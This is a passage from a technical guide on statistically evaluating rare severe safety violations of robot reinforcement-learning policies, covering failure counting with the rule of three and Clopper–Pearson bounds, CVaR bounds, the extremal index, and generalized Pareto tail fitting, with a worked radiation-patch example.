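*An extended generalized Pareto regression model for count data* (2022) adds a parameter to the discrete distribution that allows a lower threshold and keeps more of the data. *Flexible model for varying levels of zeros and outliers in count data* (2025) builds on the same distribution for counts with many zeros. With a lower threshold, however, ordinary, mild episodes also influence the estimate of the tail. If the simulator allows it, switching to a continuous margin is simpler, because the smallest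 distance to a hazard differs in almost every episode and is informative even when the robot never enters one.

### Clusters within an episode

Costs within an episode are far from independent. A robot inside a hazard at one step will probably be inside it at the next. When Tetteh and Fleming plotted cost against time for 40 episodes of each of their navigation policies, the highest-cost episodes accumulated violations over long stretches of the run. An episode with 300 violating steps is therefore much closer to one event than to 300, and treating the steps of 2,000 episodes as two million independent observations would greatly overstate the evidence.

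Steps within an episode are not independent, so the usual solution is to take one value per episode, either the total cost or the cost of the worst step. These values are independent if every episode starts from its own random reset.

When a robot runs for days without a reset, the evaluator has to decluster the record by grouping neighbouring exceedances and keeping only the largest value from each group. The extremal index, θ, describes how strongly the exceedances cluster. It lies between 0 and 1 and equals one divided by the average cluster size at very high levels. *Estimation of cluster functionals for regularly varying time series* (2021) explains that a value of 1 means large values do not cluster.

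Suppose that a warehouse robot runs for 10,000 steps and its contact force exceeds a high level at steps 101, 102, 103, 105, 400, 401, 702 and 703. *Some variations on the extremal index* (2021) describes a method called the runs estimator, which starts a new cluster whenever enough steps in a row have stayed below the level. With a required gap of three steps, the eight exceedances form three clusters, beginning at steps 101, 400 and 702. The estimate is:

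θ = clusters ÷ exceedances = 3 ÷ 8 = 0.375

The eight exceedances are 10,000 ÷ 8 = 1,250 steps apart on average, but they fall into three clusters, so separate incidents are about 3,300 steps apart. This clustering raises the estimated chance of completing another 10,000 steps without an exceedance from about e⁻⁸, or 0.03%, if all eight were independent, to about e⁻³, or 5%, if only the clusters are.

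The value of θ depends on the gap required to end a cluster. If a single step below the level is enough, step 105 becomes a separate incident and θ rises to 0.5. An evaluator should try several gaps and check that the conclusions hold for each.

### Layouts and actions

Taking one value per episode guarantees independence only if each episode has a fresh layout. Suppose one layout in 1,000 traps the robot. A test of 2,000 fresh layouts has an 86% chance of including such a layout. A test that runs 20 layouts 100 times each also has 2,000 episodes, but its chance of including one is only 2%.

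A standard formula from survey sampling gives the number of independent episodes that a test with reused layouts is worth. If there are N episodes in total, m on each layout, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two episodes on the same layout, then:

effective number of episodes = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With N = 2,000, m = 100 and a modest ρ of 0.2, the test provides about as much information as 96 independent episodes. If the policy and the simulator involve no randomness after the reset, ρ is 1 and the test provides only as much as 20.

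Random seeds, the numbers that fix a simulator's random choices, can cause the same problem unnoticed. Tetteh and Fleming reset each policy's test episodes with the same sequence of seeds, so policies on the same task faced the same 100 layouts. The comparison is fair because no policy gets easier layouts than another. But running the same script again would add nothing, and someone extending the test to 2,000 episodes would need 1,900 new seeds.

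The evaluator also has to decide how the policy picks its actions. Many policies produce a probability distribution over actions and sample from it during training. At test time, researchers often use the distribution's mean instead, as Tetteh and Fleming did. The two versions share a network but are different policies with different tails, so the test should use whichever version will be deployed. Sampling occasionally produces a run of actions that steers the robot into a hazard, but it can also free a robot that the mean action would leave stuck.

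### Episodes that end early

In many tasks a serious failure ends the episode, so the cost stops accumulating. If a car crashes at step 300 and the simulator stops there, the crash may add 1 to the episode cost, while a car that survives but spends 60 steps over the lane marking scores 60. A policy could lower its average cost by crashing early, because no further violations are counted after the episode ends.

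Simulators usually provide the information needed to correct for this. The documentation for the driving simulator MetaDrive, *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, lists cost separately from two signals that mark the end of an episode, termination (such as a crash) and truncation (such as reaching a time limit). The evaluator should record whether each episode was terminated or truncated, and why.

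If every failure that ends an episode is catastrophic, the evaluator can count all of them as exceedances, whatever their cost. If some are much worse than others, a physical score such as impact speed is better, because it does not depend on how long the episode would have lasted. Dividing the cost by the number of steps does not help, because the crash at step 300 would score 1/300 per step, still far below the 60/1,000 for the car on the lane marking.

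### More episodes or more training runs

Training the same reinforcement learning algorithm twice on the same task with different random seeds produces two different policies. Researchers therefore usually report an average over several training runs, which describes the algorithm. But someone about to deploy a robot needs to know about the one policy that will control it.

Results for SAC-Lagrangian on Hopper, a one-legged running robot, show how far apart the two can be. Tetteh and Fleming trained it three times and tested each policy for 100 episodes. The average CVaR at 0.1 was 97, almost four times the budget, with a standard deviation of 137 across the three runs. Because these CVaRs cannot be negative, the standard deviation can be that large only if one run accounts for nearly all of the total. One policy must have had a CVaR of about 290 and the other two a CVaR of 2 or less, so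 none of them was close to the average.

More test episodes of one of these policies would have shown more precisely how often that policy fails, but not how often the algorithm produces a bad one. Measuring that would have taken more training runs, which would have left each policy's rare failures as uncertain as before. Pooling the three tests into one of 300 episodes is rarely useful, because it estimates the failure rate of a policy picked at random from the three.

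Benchmark tables are especially weak evidence about a single policy's rare severe violations. Ji and colleagues based their results on ten evaluation runs spread across several seeds. Even if all ten had been episodes of the same policy, the chance of seeing an event that happens once in 100 episodes would have been less than 10%.

An evaluator who trains several policies and keeps the one with the best test results should test it again on new episodes. Luck probably contributed to its first results, which will look better than its true performance. The policy must then stay frozen, including any running averages it uses to scale its sensor readings, because any further training produces a new policy that needs a new test.

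### An example policy

The calculations below use one invented example. A robot drives between goals on a floor with patches of radiation, and its cost is 1 for each step inside a patch. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps and the budget is 25. Radiation damage builds up with exposure, so the total episode cost is a suitable severity score. Engineers have worked out that more than 500 steps of exposure in one episode would destroy the robot's electronics, so the catastrophic level is 500. The simulator does not model the damage, and no episode ends early.

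The evaluator freezes one policy and runs it for 2,000 episodes, with actions chosen exactly as they will be on the deployed robot. Each episode has a new seed and a fresh layout, so the 2,000 costs are independent. The test takes two million simulated steps, twice as many as most of Tetteh and Fleming's individual training runs. The costs are whole numbers, but the larger ones are spread over hundreds of values, so ties should matter little.

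The mean cost is 12, less than half the budget, and no episode has a cost above 500. By Markov's inequality, a true mean of 12 would still allow costs of 500 or more in up to 2.4% of episodes. At that rate, we would have expected about 48 such episodes in the test.

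## What counting failures can establish

The most direct way to measure rare severe violations is to set a catastrophic cost threshold and count the episodes that exceed it. Each episode either passes or fails, so the evaluator need not assume anything about the shape of the cost distribution. In the running example, none of the 2,000 episodes had a cost above 500. The true failure probability could still be above zero, but observing no failures limits how high it can plausibly be.

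### A test with no failures

Write p for the probability that an episode fails. If episodes are independent, the chance that N episodes all pass is (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.01, the chance of 2,000 passes in a row would be about two in a billion, so the test practically rules that value out. With p = 0.001, the chance would be 14%, which is not unusual. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance falls to 5%:

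(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/N for large N. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Episodes, all passed | Upper bound on p | 3/N | Return period at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.139 | 0.15 | 7 episodes |
| 100 | 0.0295 | 0.03 | 34 episodes |
| 1,000 | 0.00299 | 0.003 | 334 episodes |
| 2,000 | 0.00150 | 0.0015 | 668 episodes |
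| 30,000 | 0.0000999 | 0.0001 | 10,015 episodes |

In the running example, the failure probability is therefore at most about 0.15%, and the return period is at least about 670 episodes. This bound is 16 times lower than the 2.4% from Markov's inequality. But if the true rate were at the bound, a robot that ran 500 episodes a day would destroy its electronics every 32 hours on average.

The 95% confidence level means that an evaluator who applied this method to many policies would get a bound below the true failure probability at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that this policy's failure probability p has a 95% chance of being below 0.0015, because that chance also depends on how plausible each value of p was before the test. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 in the formula, and the bound rises to about 4.6/N, or 0.0023 in the example.

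Tests on physical robots usually include far too few trials to measure rare failures. Most studies base their success rates on about 20 to 40 trials, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025). For example, *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) uses 30 trials per method on each task. Thirty successes out of 30 would still be compatible with a failure rate of 9.5%. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses ten trials, and its table of confidence intervals shows that ten successes out of ten are compatible with a success rate of 72%.

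### Tests with some failures

If k of the N episodes fail, the upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of k or fewer failures is 5%. The number of failures has a binomial distribution, so the equation to solve is:

Σ (N choose j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(N − j) = 0.05, summing over j from 0 to k

This is the upper Clopper–Pearson bound, published in 1934. With k = 0, only one term remains and the equation reduces to the earlier one. Software usually computes the bound as the 0.95 quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k. If one of the 2,000 episodes had cost more than 500, the bound would have been 0.0024, or a return period of about 420 episodes.

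Some better-known confidence intervals are unreliable for rare events. The textbook 95% interval is the observed failure rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If a test records no failures, the rate and its estimated standard error are both zero, so the interval runs from zero to zero, as if the policy could never fail.

The Wilson interval, which both of the 2026 robot studies above use, avoids that absurdity but is still an approximation. After a clean test, its one-sided 95% upper bound is about 2.7/N. If the true failure probability were 2.8/N, about 6% of tests would be clean and give a bound that is too low, more than the 5% allowed. The Clopper–Pearson bound keeps the probability of this error at or below 5% for every N and every p, although it is often a little higher than necessary.

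### How many episodes a target requires

Showing with 95% confidence that failures occur less than once in 10,000 episodes requires 29,956 episodes without a failure. In the running example, that means about 30 million simulated steps, which is feasible. One physical robot running 500 episodes a day would need 60 days.

A policy can meet the target and still fail such a test. Suppose it fails once in 20,000 episodes, half the permitted rate. It has only a 22% chance of getting through 29,956 episodes without a failure. A longer test that permits some failures gives a good policy a better chance with the same protection against a bad one:

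| Failures permitted | Episodes needed to show p is below 1 in 10,000 | Chance that a policy with p = 1 in 20,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 31% |
| 5 | 105,100 | 57% |
| 10 | 169,600 | 77% |

The number of episodes needed for plain counting rises in proportion to the rarity of the event, so a target rate of one in a million requires about three million episodes without a violation. Importance sampling can reduce that number by making dangerous episodes more common in the test and then correcting for the change.

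### The chance of a new record

Counting also gives the probability that the next episode will be worse than every episode in the test. If the scores are continuous, independent and drawn from the same distribution, then each of the N + 1 episodes (N in the test plus the next one) is equally likely to have the highest score. The next episode is therefore the worst with probability 1/(N + 1), whatever the distribution. After 2,000 test episodes, the probability is 1 in 2,001. Ties between whole-number costs make it slightly lower, because an episode that only equals the previous worst is not counted as worse.

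By the same reasoning, the probability that at least one of the next m episodes breaks the record is m/(N + m). A robot that ran 500 episodes a day would have an even chance of breaking it within four days and a 90% chance within 36. An evaluator who treats the highest cost in the test as the worst case should therefore expect to be wrong soon after deployment.

These probabilities are averages over all the tests the evaluator might have run, and the record from a particular test may be unusually likely to be exceeded. The rule of three also applies here, because the chance that N episodes all stay below a level with exceedance probability q is (1 − q)^N. With 95% confidence, the record's exceedance probability is at most 3/N.

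### CVaR from ten episodes

CVaR at 0.1 uses the costs themselves, so it keeps information that a pass-or-fail count discards. But in a test of 100 episodes it depends on only ten of them, which Tetteh and Fleming list as a limitation of their study.

Consider a policy that costs 20 in 99.5% of episodes and 1,000 in the other 0.5%. Its mean cost is 24.9, just within a budget of 25, and its true CVaR at 0.1 is 69. With 100 test episodes, the estimate depends entirely on how many of the costly episodes happen to appear:

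| Episodes costing 1,000 | Chance | Estimated CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 20 |
| 1 | 30% | 118 |
| 2 or more | 9% | 216 or more |

No test of this length can produce an estimate near 69, and in three out of five such tests the policy would appear to meet a budget of 25. With 2,000 episodes, the estimate would be the average of the 200 highest costs and would typically fall within about 15 of the true value.

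When the cost has a known maximum, an evaluator can put an upper bound on CVaR without assuming a tail shape. A maximum is essential, because otherwise an event too rare to appear in the test could have any cost at all. Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, give a readable version of a bound that Thomas and Learned-Miller published in 2019. If b is the maximum cost and 1 − δ is the confidence level, then:

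CVaR at α ≤ (1 − ε/α) × (sample CVaR at α − ε) + (ε/α) × b, where ε = √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2N)

ε is a margin of error that holds at every cost level at once. With 95% confidence, the true fraction of episodes above any level is at most ε higher than the fraction in the test. The bound assumes the worst case, in which all the episodes in this extra fraction have the maximum cost.

At N = 100 and 95% confidence, ε is 0.122, so the extra fraction could fill the whole worst tenth. For a yes-or-no cost over 1,000 steps, the bound is then 1,000, the maximum possible cost, regardless of the test results. It can fall below that maximum only with at least 150 episodes. Even at N = 2,000, ε is 0.027, about 27% of the worst tenth, so the bound cannot be lower than 274. Lowering it to a budget of 25 would take about 240,000 episodes, all with zero cost.

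Plain counting gives a much tighter bound in that extreme case. If 2,000 episodes all had zero cost, the rule of three would limit non-zero costs to 0.15% of episodes. Those episodes could make up at most 1.5% of the worst tenth, so CVaR at 0.1 could be at most 15. The general bound is much weaker because it uses the same margin of error for rare events as for common ones, although the frequency of rare events can be estimated with a smaller margin. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) has a sharper inequality, in which the error depends on CVaR itself and not on the cost's whole range. This helps when CVaR is far below the maximum cost.

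### A certificate for policies from outside suppliers

Companies may have to judge a policy that a supplier provides only as a sealed program or an online service. They can still count its failures, because counting requires only observing the policy's behaviour. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) use counting as an acceptance test. An episode fails if the policy does not achieve its task or if the episode cost exceeds a limit, which they set at 100. The test therefore catches policies that stay safe by doing nothing as well as those that do their task unsafely.

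GS and colleagues trained one policy with each of four algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks, one with a running robot (Ant) and two with robots that drive to goals (Car and Point). PPO and TRPO did not use the safety cost during training, while their Lagrangian versions had a cost limit of 25. Each policy ran 10,000 episodes in every test condition. A policy passed a condition if the Clopper–Pearson bound on its failure probability was 5% or less.

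Testing more conditions makes it more likely that at least one bound will be too low by chance. GS and colleagues therefore divided the permitted error of 10% equally among the conditions in each set, a method called the Bonferroni correction. With nine conditions, each bound has a confidence level of 98.9%, and the chance that any of the nine is too low is at most 10%.

Only two of the 12 policies passed without added noise. These six results show how the combined measure works:

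| Task and algorithm | Task failed | Cost over 100 | Either | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, TRPO | 1.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% | Fail |
| Ant, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.0% | Pass |
| Car, PPO | 0.0% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 20.4% | Fail |
| Car, TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% | Fail |
| Point, PPO-Lagrangian | 5.8% | 2.0% | 7.8% | 8.4% | Fail |
| Point, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.3% | Pass |

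PPO on Car always reached its goal, but its cost was too high in one out of five episodes. PPO-Lagrangian on Point met the safety requirement, but it missed its goal too often to pass.

The next step was to add random noise to the policy's sensor readings and actions, at three strengths each, which makes a grid of nine conditions. The conditions that a policy passes form its certified operating range. On Point, TRPO-Lagrangian passed at every strength of action noise as long as its sensors were accurate. With the weaker Gaussian sensor noise, its failure rate rose from 2.9% to 38.9%. On Ant, the same sensor noise made TRPO-Lagrangian fail its task in 92% of episodes, yet no episode's cost exceeded 100, so an evaluator who counted only safety violations would have found none.

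Results close to the pass mark are less informative. TRPO-Lagrangian on Car failed without noise but passed with either level of Gaussian action noise when its sensors were accurate. Noise probably did not make it safer, since its failure rates were 4.6%, 4.4% and 4.35%, and differences this small could arise by chance in tests of 10,000 episodes. A policy that fails certification may still have a true failure rate below 5%, because failing means only that the test did not show this.

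The certificate also depends heavily on the cost limit. For TRPO-Lagrangian on Point, with small bounded disturbances to its readings and actions, the average upper bound across the grid was 47.5% at a limit of 25 and 3.3% at a limit of 100. It fell to 1.19% at a limit of 500 and 1.07% at 1,000, where the only remaining failures were task failures. The gap between the last two figures suggests that roughly one episode in 1,000 reached the goal but cost more than 500. Evaluators cannot detect a problem of that size from a combined failure rate with a 5% pass mark, so those concerned with rare severe violations should count them separately.

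GS and colleagues also use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the mean cost. It requires only independent scores with a known range. With 10,000 episodes and a range of 1,000, it adds 15 to the observed mean. In the running example, it would add 27 to the observed mean of 12 at 95% confidence, giving a bound of 39. That would not even show that the true mean is within the budget of 25. Badithela and colleagues use a newer method that also needs only a known range and can give tighter intervals.

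### When to stop testing

GS and colleagues calculate that 45 episodes without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence. The required number rises to 77 episodes with one failure, 105 with two and 2,275 with 100. They suggest saving effort by starting with a few episodes and adding more only while a pass still looks possible. This allocates effort sensibly, but the 90% confidence guarantee no longer holds if the evaluator keeps using the ordinary bound.

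A policy with a true failure rate of exactly 5% has the intended 10% chance of passing 45 episodes without a failure. If the evaluator responds to one failure by extending the test to 77 episodes, the policy gets another chance to pass, and its total probability of passing rises to 14.5%. Extending the test again to 105 episodes after a second failure raises the total to 17.6%.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of episodes and the permitted number of failures before the test starts. Sequential methods let an evaluator check the results as they arrive. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses such a method to compare robot policies. It keeps a running measure of evidence and uses Ville's inequality to limit the chance that the measure ever becomes large by luck.

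### What the count leaves out

The bound is valid for any tail shape, but only if the episodes are independent and every failure is recorded. If the 2,000 episodes had reused 20 layouts, they might have provided only as much information as 96 independent ones, as calculated earlier, and the bound would have been roughly 3% instead of 0.15%. The bound is also too low if failures are missed. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, warn that an automatic judge of robot trials can agree well with humans on average and still make systematic errors on rare critical failures. If a judge recognised only half of all catastrophic episodes, a test with no recorded failures would give a bound twice as high.

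The test conditions must also match those in deployment. On Car, GS and colleagues found that a mild change in how the simulator arranges its layouts raised PPO's failure rate from 19.5% to 90.9%, and TRPO-Lagrangian's from 4.6% to 18.9%. The ten thousand episodes run with the old layouts gave a precise estimate of the failure rate for those layouts only.

Moving from simulation to hardware changes the conditions too. Badithela and colleagues correct for this by running some real trials and simulating the same situations. They use the average difference between the paired results to adjust the average from a much larger set of simulations. In their experiments, this reduced the number of hardware trials needed for a given precision by 20–25%. The method helps less with rare failures because the correction depends on the few real trials. If 60 pairs all agreed, the real and simulated outcomes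 could still differ in up to 5% of cases.

Even when every assumption holds, a count of failures leaves out near misses. Suppose the highest cost in 2,000 episodes is 90 for one policy and 490 for another, and the second policy has ten episodes above 400. Neither has exceeded 500, so both get the same upper bound of 0.0015 on the chance of exceeding it. Most engineers would worry more about the second policy, with good reason, but using its ten near misses to estimate that chance requires a model of how quickly the tail of the cost distribution falls off.

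## Fitting the tail beyond the worst observed episode

None of the 2,000 test episodes in the running example had a cost above 500, but 100 had a cost above 60. The peaks-over-threshold method fits a curve to those 100 costs to estimate how quickly episodes become rarer as the cost rises, then extends the curve to 500. *A hybrid-Hill estimator enabled by heavy-tailed block maxima* (2025) traces the method to a 1970 paper by Todorovic and Zelenhasic. A theorem from a few years later justifies the method.

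### The theorem

Let X be the severity score of an episode and F its distribution function, so that F(x) is the probability of a score of x or less. If an episode scores above a threshold u, its excess is X − u. With u = 60, a cost of 85 has an excess of 25. The excess distribution Fᵤ gives the probability that an excess is y or less:

Fᵤ(y) = P(X − u ≤ y, given X > u) = (F(u + y) − F(u)) ÷ (1 − F(u))

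Balkema and de Haan in 1974, and Pickands in 1975, proved that for a wide class of distributions, Fᵤ gets ever closer to a generalized Pareto distribution as the threshold rises. This family has two parameters, a scale σ > 0 and a shape ξ:

G(y) = 1 − (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ) if ξ ≠ 0

G(y) = 1 − e^(−y/σ) if ξ = 0

If ξ is zero or positive, y can be any positive number. If ξ is negative, y cannot exceed −σ/ξ.

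Troop, Godin and Yu (2019), in *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR*, give the full statement of the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem. Write xₘₐₓ for the highest possible score, which may be infinite. If F meets the condition below, then there is a positive function σ(u) such that:

sup |Fᵤ(y) − G(y)| → 0 as u → xₘₐₓ, where G has shape ξ and scale σ(u)

The supremum (sup) is the largest gap between the two curves over all y from 0 to xₘₐₓ − u. The scale can change with the threshold, but the shape stays the same.

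The condition concerns the highest of n independent scores. Its distribution function is F(x)ⁿ, because the highest score is x or less only if all n scores are. F meets the condition if there are constants aₙ > 0 and bₙ such that:

F(aₙx + bₙ)ⁿ → H(x) as n → ∞

Here H is a generalized extreme value distribution, the family that describes maxima, with the same shape ξ. As n grows, the distribution of the maximum, after subtracting bₙ and dividing by aₙ, must approach H. Troop and colleagues state that all common continuous distributions meet this condition, including the uniform, normal, exponential and Student t distributions.

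Episode costs in the running example do not strictly meet the theorem's condition, because they are whole numbers capped at 1,000. At a threshold of 999, the only possible excess is 1, which no smooth curve describes. The theorem is still a good reason to try this family where costs are well below the cap and spread over many values, but it does not guarantee that the family will fit or specify how high the threshold must be.

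### Why there is only one family

By the central limit theorem, sums of many independent numbers tend to follow a normal distribution, whatever the distribution of each number. Excesses over a high threshold also tend towards a single family of distributions, because an excess over a high threshold is also part of an excess over a lower one. For example, episodes that cost more than 120 are the worst of those that cost more than 60.

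Suppose that the shape of the excess distribution settles down as the threshold rises. Raising the threshold again must then leave the shape as it is, and can only stretch or shrink the distribution. Write S(y) for the probability that an excess is greater than y. For every further rise w in the threshold, there must be a stretching factor c(w) such that:

S(w + y) ÷ S(w) = S(y ÷ c(w))

The left side is the probability that an excess already greater than w goes at least y further. The right side is the original distribution, stretched by c(w). If c(w) is always 1, the only continuous solution is the exponential distribution. If c(w) changes with w, the solutions are the other members of the generalized Pareto family.

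If excesses over u follow a distribution in this family with scale σ and shape ξ, excesses over a higher threshold u + w have scale σ + ξw and the same shape. For example, if the scale is 30 and the shape is 0.2 at a threshold of 60, the scale at a threshold of 120 is 30 + 0.2 × 60 = 42.

### What the shape parameter means

The scale sets the size of a typical excess, while the shape determines how quickly very large excesses become rare. With a scale of 30, three values of the shape give these probabilities:

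| Shape | Excess over 30 | Excess over 100 | Excess over 440 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 33% | 0.4% | Impossible |
| 0 | 37% | 3.6% | 1 in 2.3 million |
| 0.2 | 40% | 7.8% | 1 in 941 |

The three tails are hard to tell apart at an excess of 30. At an excess of 440, which corresponds to a cost of 500 in the running example, the probability of exceeding that level is about 2,500 times higher with a shape of 0.2 than with a shape of 0.

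A negative shape means the tail has an upper limit. For example, *A horse racing between the block maxima method and the peak-over-threshold approach* (Bücher and Zhou, 2018) lists a shape of −1 for the uniform distribution. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1,000, those above 900 are spread evenly between 900 and 1,000, so no excess over 900 can be greater than 100.

A shape of zero means the tail falls off exponentially. Suppose a robot caught in a patch of radiation has a 1 in 30 chance of getting out at each step. It will stay for another 30 steps on average, however long it has been there. Excesses over any threshold therefore have almost exactly the same exponential distribution. The normal distribution also has a shape of zero, although its excesses approach the exponential form only slowly.

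A positive shape means the tail is heavy, falling off more slowly than any exponential. This can happen if some layouts are harder to escape than others. A robot that has been in a patch for 200 steps is probably in a difficult layout and is therefore likely to stay longer than a robot that has just entered. If the chance of escape per step varies across layouts according to a gamma distribution (a common model for positive quantities), the length of the stay has very nearly a generalized Pareto distribution with a positive shape. An average chance of 1 in 30, with a standard deviation of 45% of that average, gives a scale of 30 and a shape of 0.2.

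### The fitting procedure

*Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024) describes the procedure for the total cost of an episode. The evaluator chooses a threshold u, subtracts u from every cost above it to get the excesses, fits the scale and shape to these excesses, and puts the fitted values into a formula for the risk. The theorem's approximation may be poor if the threshold is too low, but too few excesses remain if it is too high. The running example has a threshold of 60 and 100 excesses.

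The usual way to fit the scale and shape is maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed excesses most probable. For k excesses y₁ to yₖ and a non-zero shape, the quantity to maximise is the log-likelihood:

−k ln σ − (1 + 1/ξ) × Σ ln(1 + ξyᵢ/σ), summing over i from 1 to k

There is no formula for the best values, so software searches for them numerically. The largest excesses strongly influence the estimated shape. For example, an excess of 250 has a likelihood 2.7 times as high under a scale of 30 and a shape of 0.2 as under an exponential distribution with the same mean of 37.5. A few excesses of that size would therefore raise the estimate. For tails with a hard limit, Bücher and Zhou note that the usual large-sample theory of maximum likelihood requires a shape above −0.5.

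Davar and colleagues also give a method that needs no search. If Ȳ is the mean excess and S² is the variance of the excesses, the estimates are:

ξ = (S² − Ȳ²) ÷ 2S² and σ = Ȳ(S² + Ȳ²) ÷ 2S²

An exponential distribution has a standard deviation equal to its mean, which makes the estimated shape zero. A mean excess of 37.5 with a standard deviation of 48.4 gives a shape of 0.2 and a scale of 30. However, the estimated shape is always below 0.5, so this method would underestimate the weight of a very heavy tail.

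The fitted distribution applies only to episodes above the threshold. To get a probability for any episode, the evaluator multiplies by the fraction of episodes above the threshold, ζ = k/N:

P(X > x) = ζ × (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The return period is the reciprocal of this probability. Setting the probability to 1/m and solving for x gives the m-episode return level:

return level = u + (σ/ξ) × ((mζ)^ξ − 1)

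Averaging the return levels over the worst fraction α of episodes gives CVaR at α:

CVaR at α = u + σ/(1 − ξ) × (1 + ((ζ/α)^ξ − 1)/ξ)

These formulas apply only above the threshold, so mζ must be at least 1 and α at most ζ. If the shape is zero, the exceedance probability is ζe^(−(x − u)/σ), the return level is u + σ ln(mζ), and CVaR is u + σ(1 + ln(ζ/α)).

The CVaR formula also requires a shape below 1. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (Troop, Godin and Yu, 2021) explains that a distribution with a shape of 1 or more has an infinite mean and therefore an infinite CVaR. An episode cost capped at 1,000 cannot have an infinite mean, so a fitted shape of 1 or more would be a sign that the model does not suit the data.

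### The running example

Suppose that maximum likelihood gives a scale of 30 and a shape of 0.2 for the 100 excesses over 60. The fraction of episodes above the threshold is 100 ÷ 2,000 = 0.05. The probability that an episode costs more than 500 is then:

0.05 × (1 + 0.2 × 440 ÷ 30)^(−5) = 0.05 × 3.933^(−5) = 0.000053

This is about 5.3 in 100,000, a return period of roughly 18,800 episodes. A robot that ran 500 episodes a day would destroy its electronics about once every 38 days. The same calculation for other costs gives:

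| Episode cost above | Exceedance probability | Return period | Expected number in 2,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.05 | 20 episodes | 100 |
| 100 | 0.0153 | 65 episodes | 31 |
| 200 | 0.00185 | 540 episodes | 3.7 |
| 300 | 0.00042 | 2,380 episodes | 0.8 |
| 500 | 0.000053 | 18,800 episodes | 0.1 |

The evaluator can compare the last column with the actual counts. If 15 of the 2,000 episodes had cost more than 200, the fit would clearly be wrong. The evaluator can't check the fit this way at 500, because the fit predicts that nine out of ten tests will have no episode that costly.

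For the 10,000-episode return level, mζ is 500, so the level is 60 + 150 × (500^0.2 − 1), or about 430. CVaR is 169 at 0.01 and 320 at 0.001. A sample average would use only the 20 highest costs to estimate the first and the two highest to estimate the second, whereas the fit uses all 100 excesses for both. The fit cannot provide CVaR at 0.1, because half of the worst tenth of episodes are below the threshold, but the evaluator can estimate it by averaging the 200 highest costs.

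Counting failures could establish only that the return period was at least 668 episodes. The fitted value is 28 times as long, but it is an estimate, not a bound, and its error bars are wide because there are only 100 excesses. It also assumes that the curve continues unchanged beyond the data. The fitted 2,000-episode return level is 287, so the worst cost in a test of this length would typically be around 300. Between 300 and 500, the estimate relies entirely on the model.

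The fitted curve also continues past the ceiling, giving impossible costs above 1,000 a probability of about 2.5 in a million. This is only about 5% of the probability above 500, so removing it would lower the estimate from 5.3 to 5.1 in 100,000. The formula gives a CVaR of 560 at 0.0001, and treating every impossible cost as exactly 1,000 would reduce it only to 553. If the catastrophic level had been 950, most of the estimated probability above it would have belonged to impossible costs, and the fit would have been of little use.

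### Block maxima

The older way to estimate a tail is to divide the data into equal blocks, keep only the highest value from each, and fit the generalized extreme value distribution to those maxima:

H(x) = exp(−(1 + ξ(x − μ)/s)^(−1/ξ))

The generalized extreme value distribution has a location μ, a scale s and the same shape ξ as the excesses. When the shape is zero, it becomes the Gumbel distribution, exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/s)). The block maxima method assumes that each block is large enough for its maximum to follow the generalized extreme value distribution, whereas peaks over threshold assumes that the threshold is high enough for the excesses to follow a generalized Pareto distribution.

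In the running example, the evaluator could divide the 2,000 episodes into 20 blocks of 100. If the tail fitted above is correct, the block maxima have a location of 117, a scale of 41 and a shape of 0.2. About one block in 189 has a maximum above 500, which again corresponds to a return period of nearly 19,000 episodes. Both methods describe the same tail, but here the earlier fit uses 100 values and the block maxima fit uses 20.

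Block maxima also discard some of the most informative episodes, because only one counts when two of the highest costs fall in the same block. On average, the 20 maxima would include only about 13 of the 20 highest costs in the test. *A hybrid-Hill estimator enabled by heavy-tailed block maxima* points out that larger blocks waste more data, while the maxima of smaller blocks may be too far from the limiting distribution.

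Statisticians have generally regarded peaks over threshold as more efficient for this reason, but theoretical comparisons don't always favor it. *On the block maxima method in extreme value theory* (2013) found that, in large samples, block maxima always gave lower-variance estimates of the shape and of quantiles. Bücher and Zhou explain that this holds when both methods use the same number of values, and that block maxima then have a larger bias. When each method uses the number of values that suits it best, peaks over threshold with maximum likelihood has the lowest overall error of the four combinations they compare. That result covers shapes between −0.5 and 0.5 when both methods converge at the same rate. For some other distributions, block maxima converge faster.

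A 2009 simulation study by Caires, which the 2013 paper summarises, found that peaks over threshold was more accurate when blocks averaged at least two exceedances. The running example averages five per block, so peaks over threshold is the better choice.

Block maxima are preferable when they are the only data available, as with old river records that list just the highest level of each year, or a robot log that contains only the peak contact force for each day. They are also convenient for a robot that runs continuously, because its high readings come in clusters. Bücher and Zhou show that block maxima then give return levels for whole blocks directly, such as the force that a robot exceeds on one day in 1,000. Peaks over threshold would also require an estimate of the extremal index, which measures clustering. However, peaks over threshold is the simpler method for finding the probability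 that a single reading exceeds some level.

### A straight line through the highest scores

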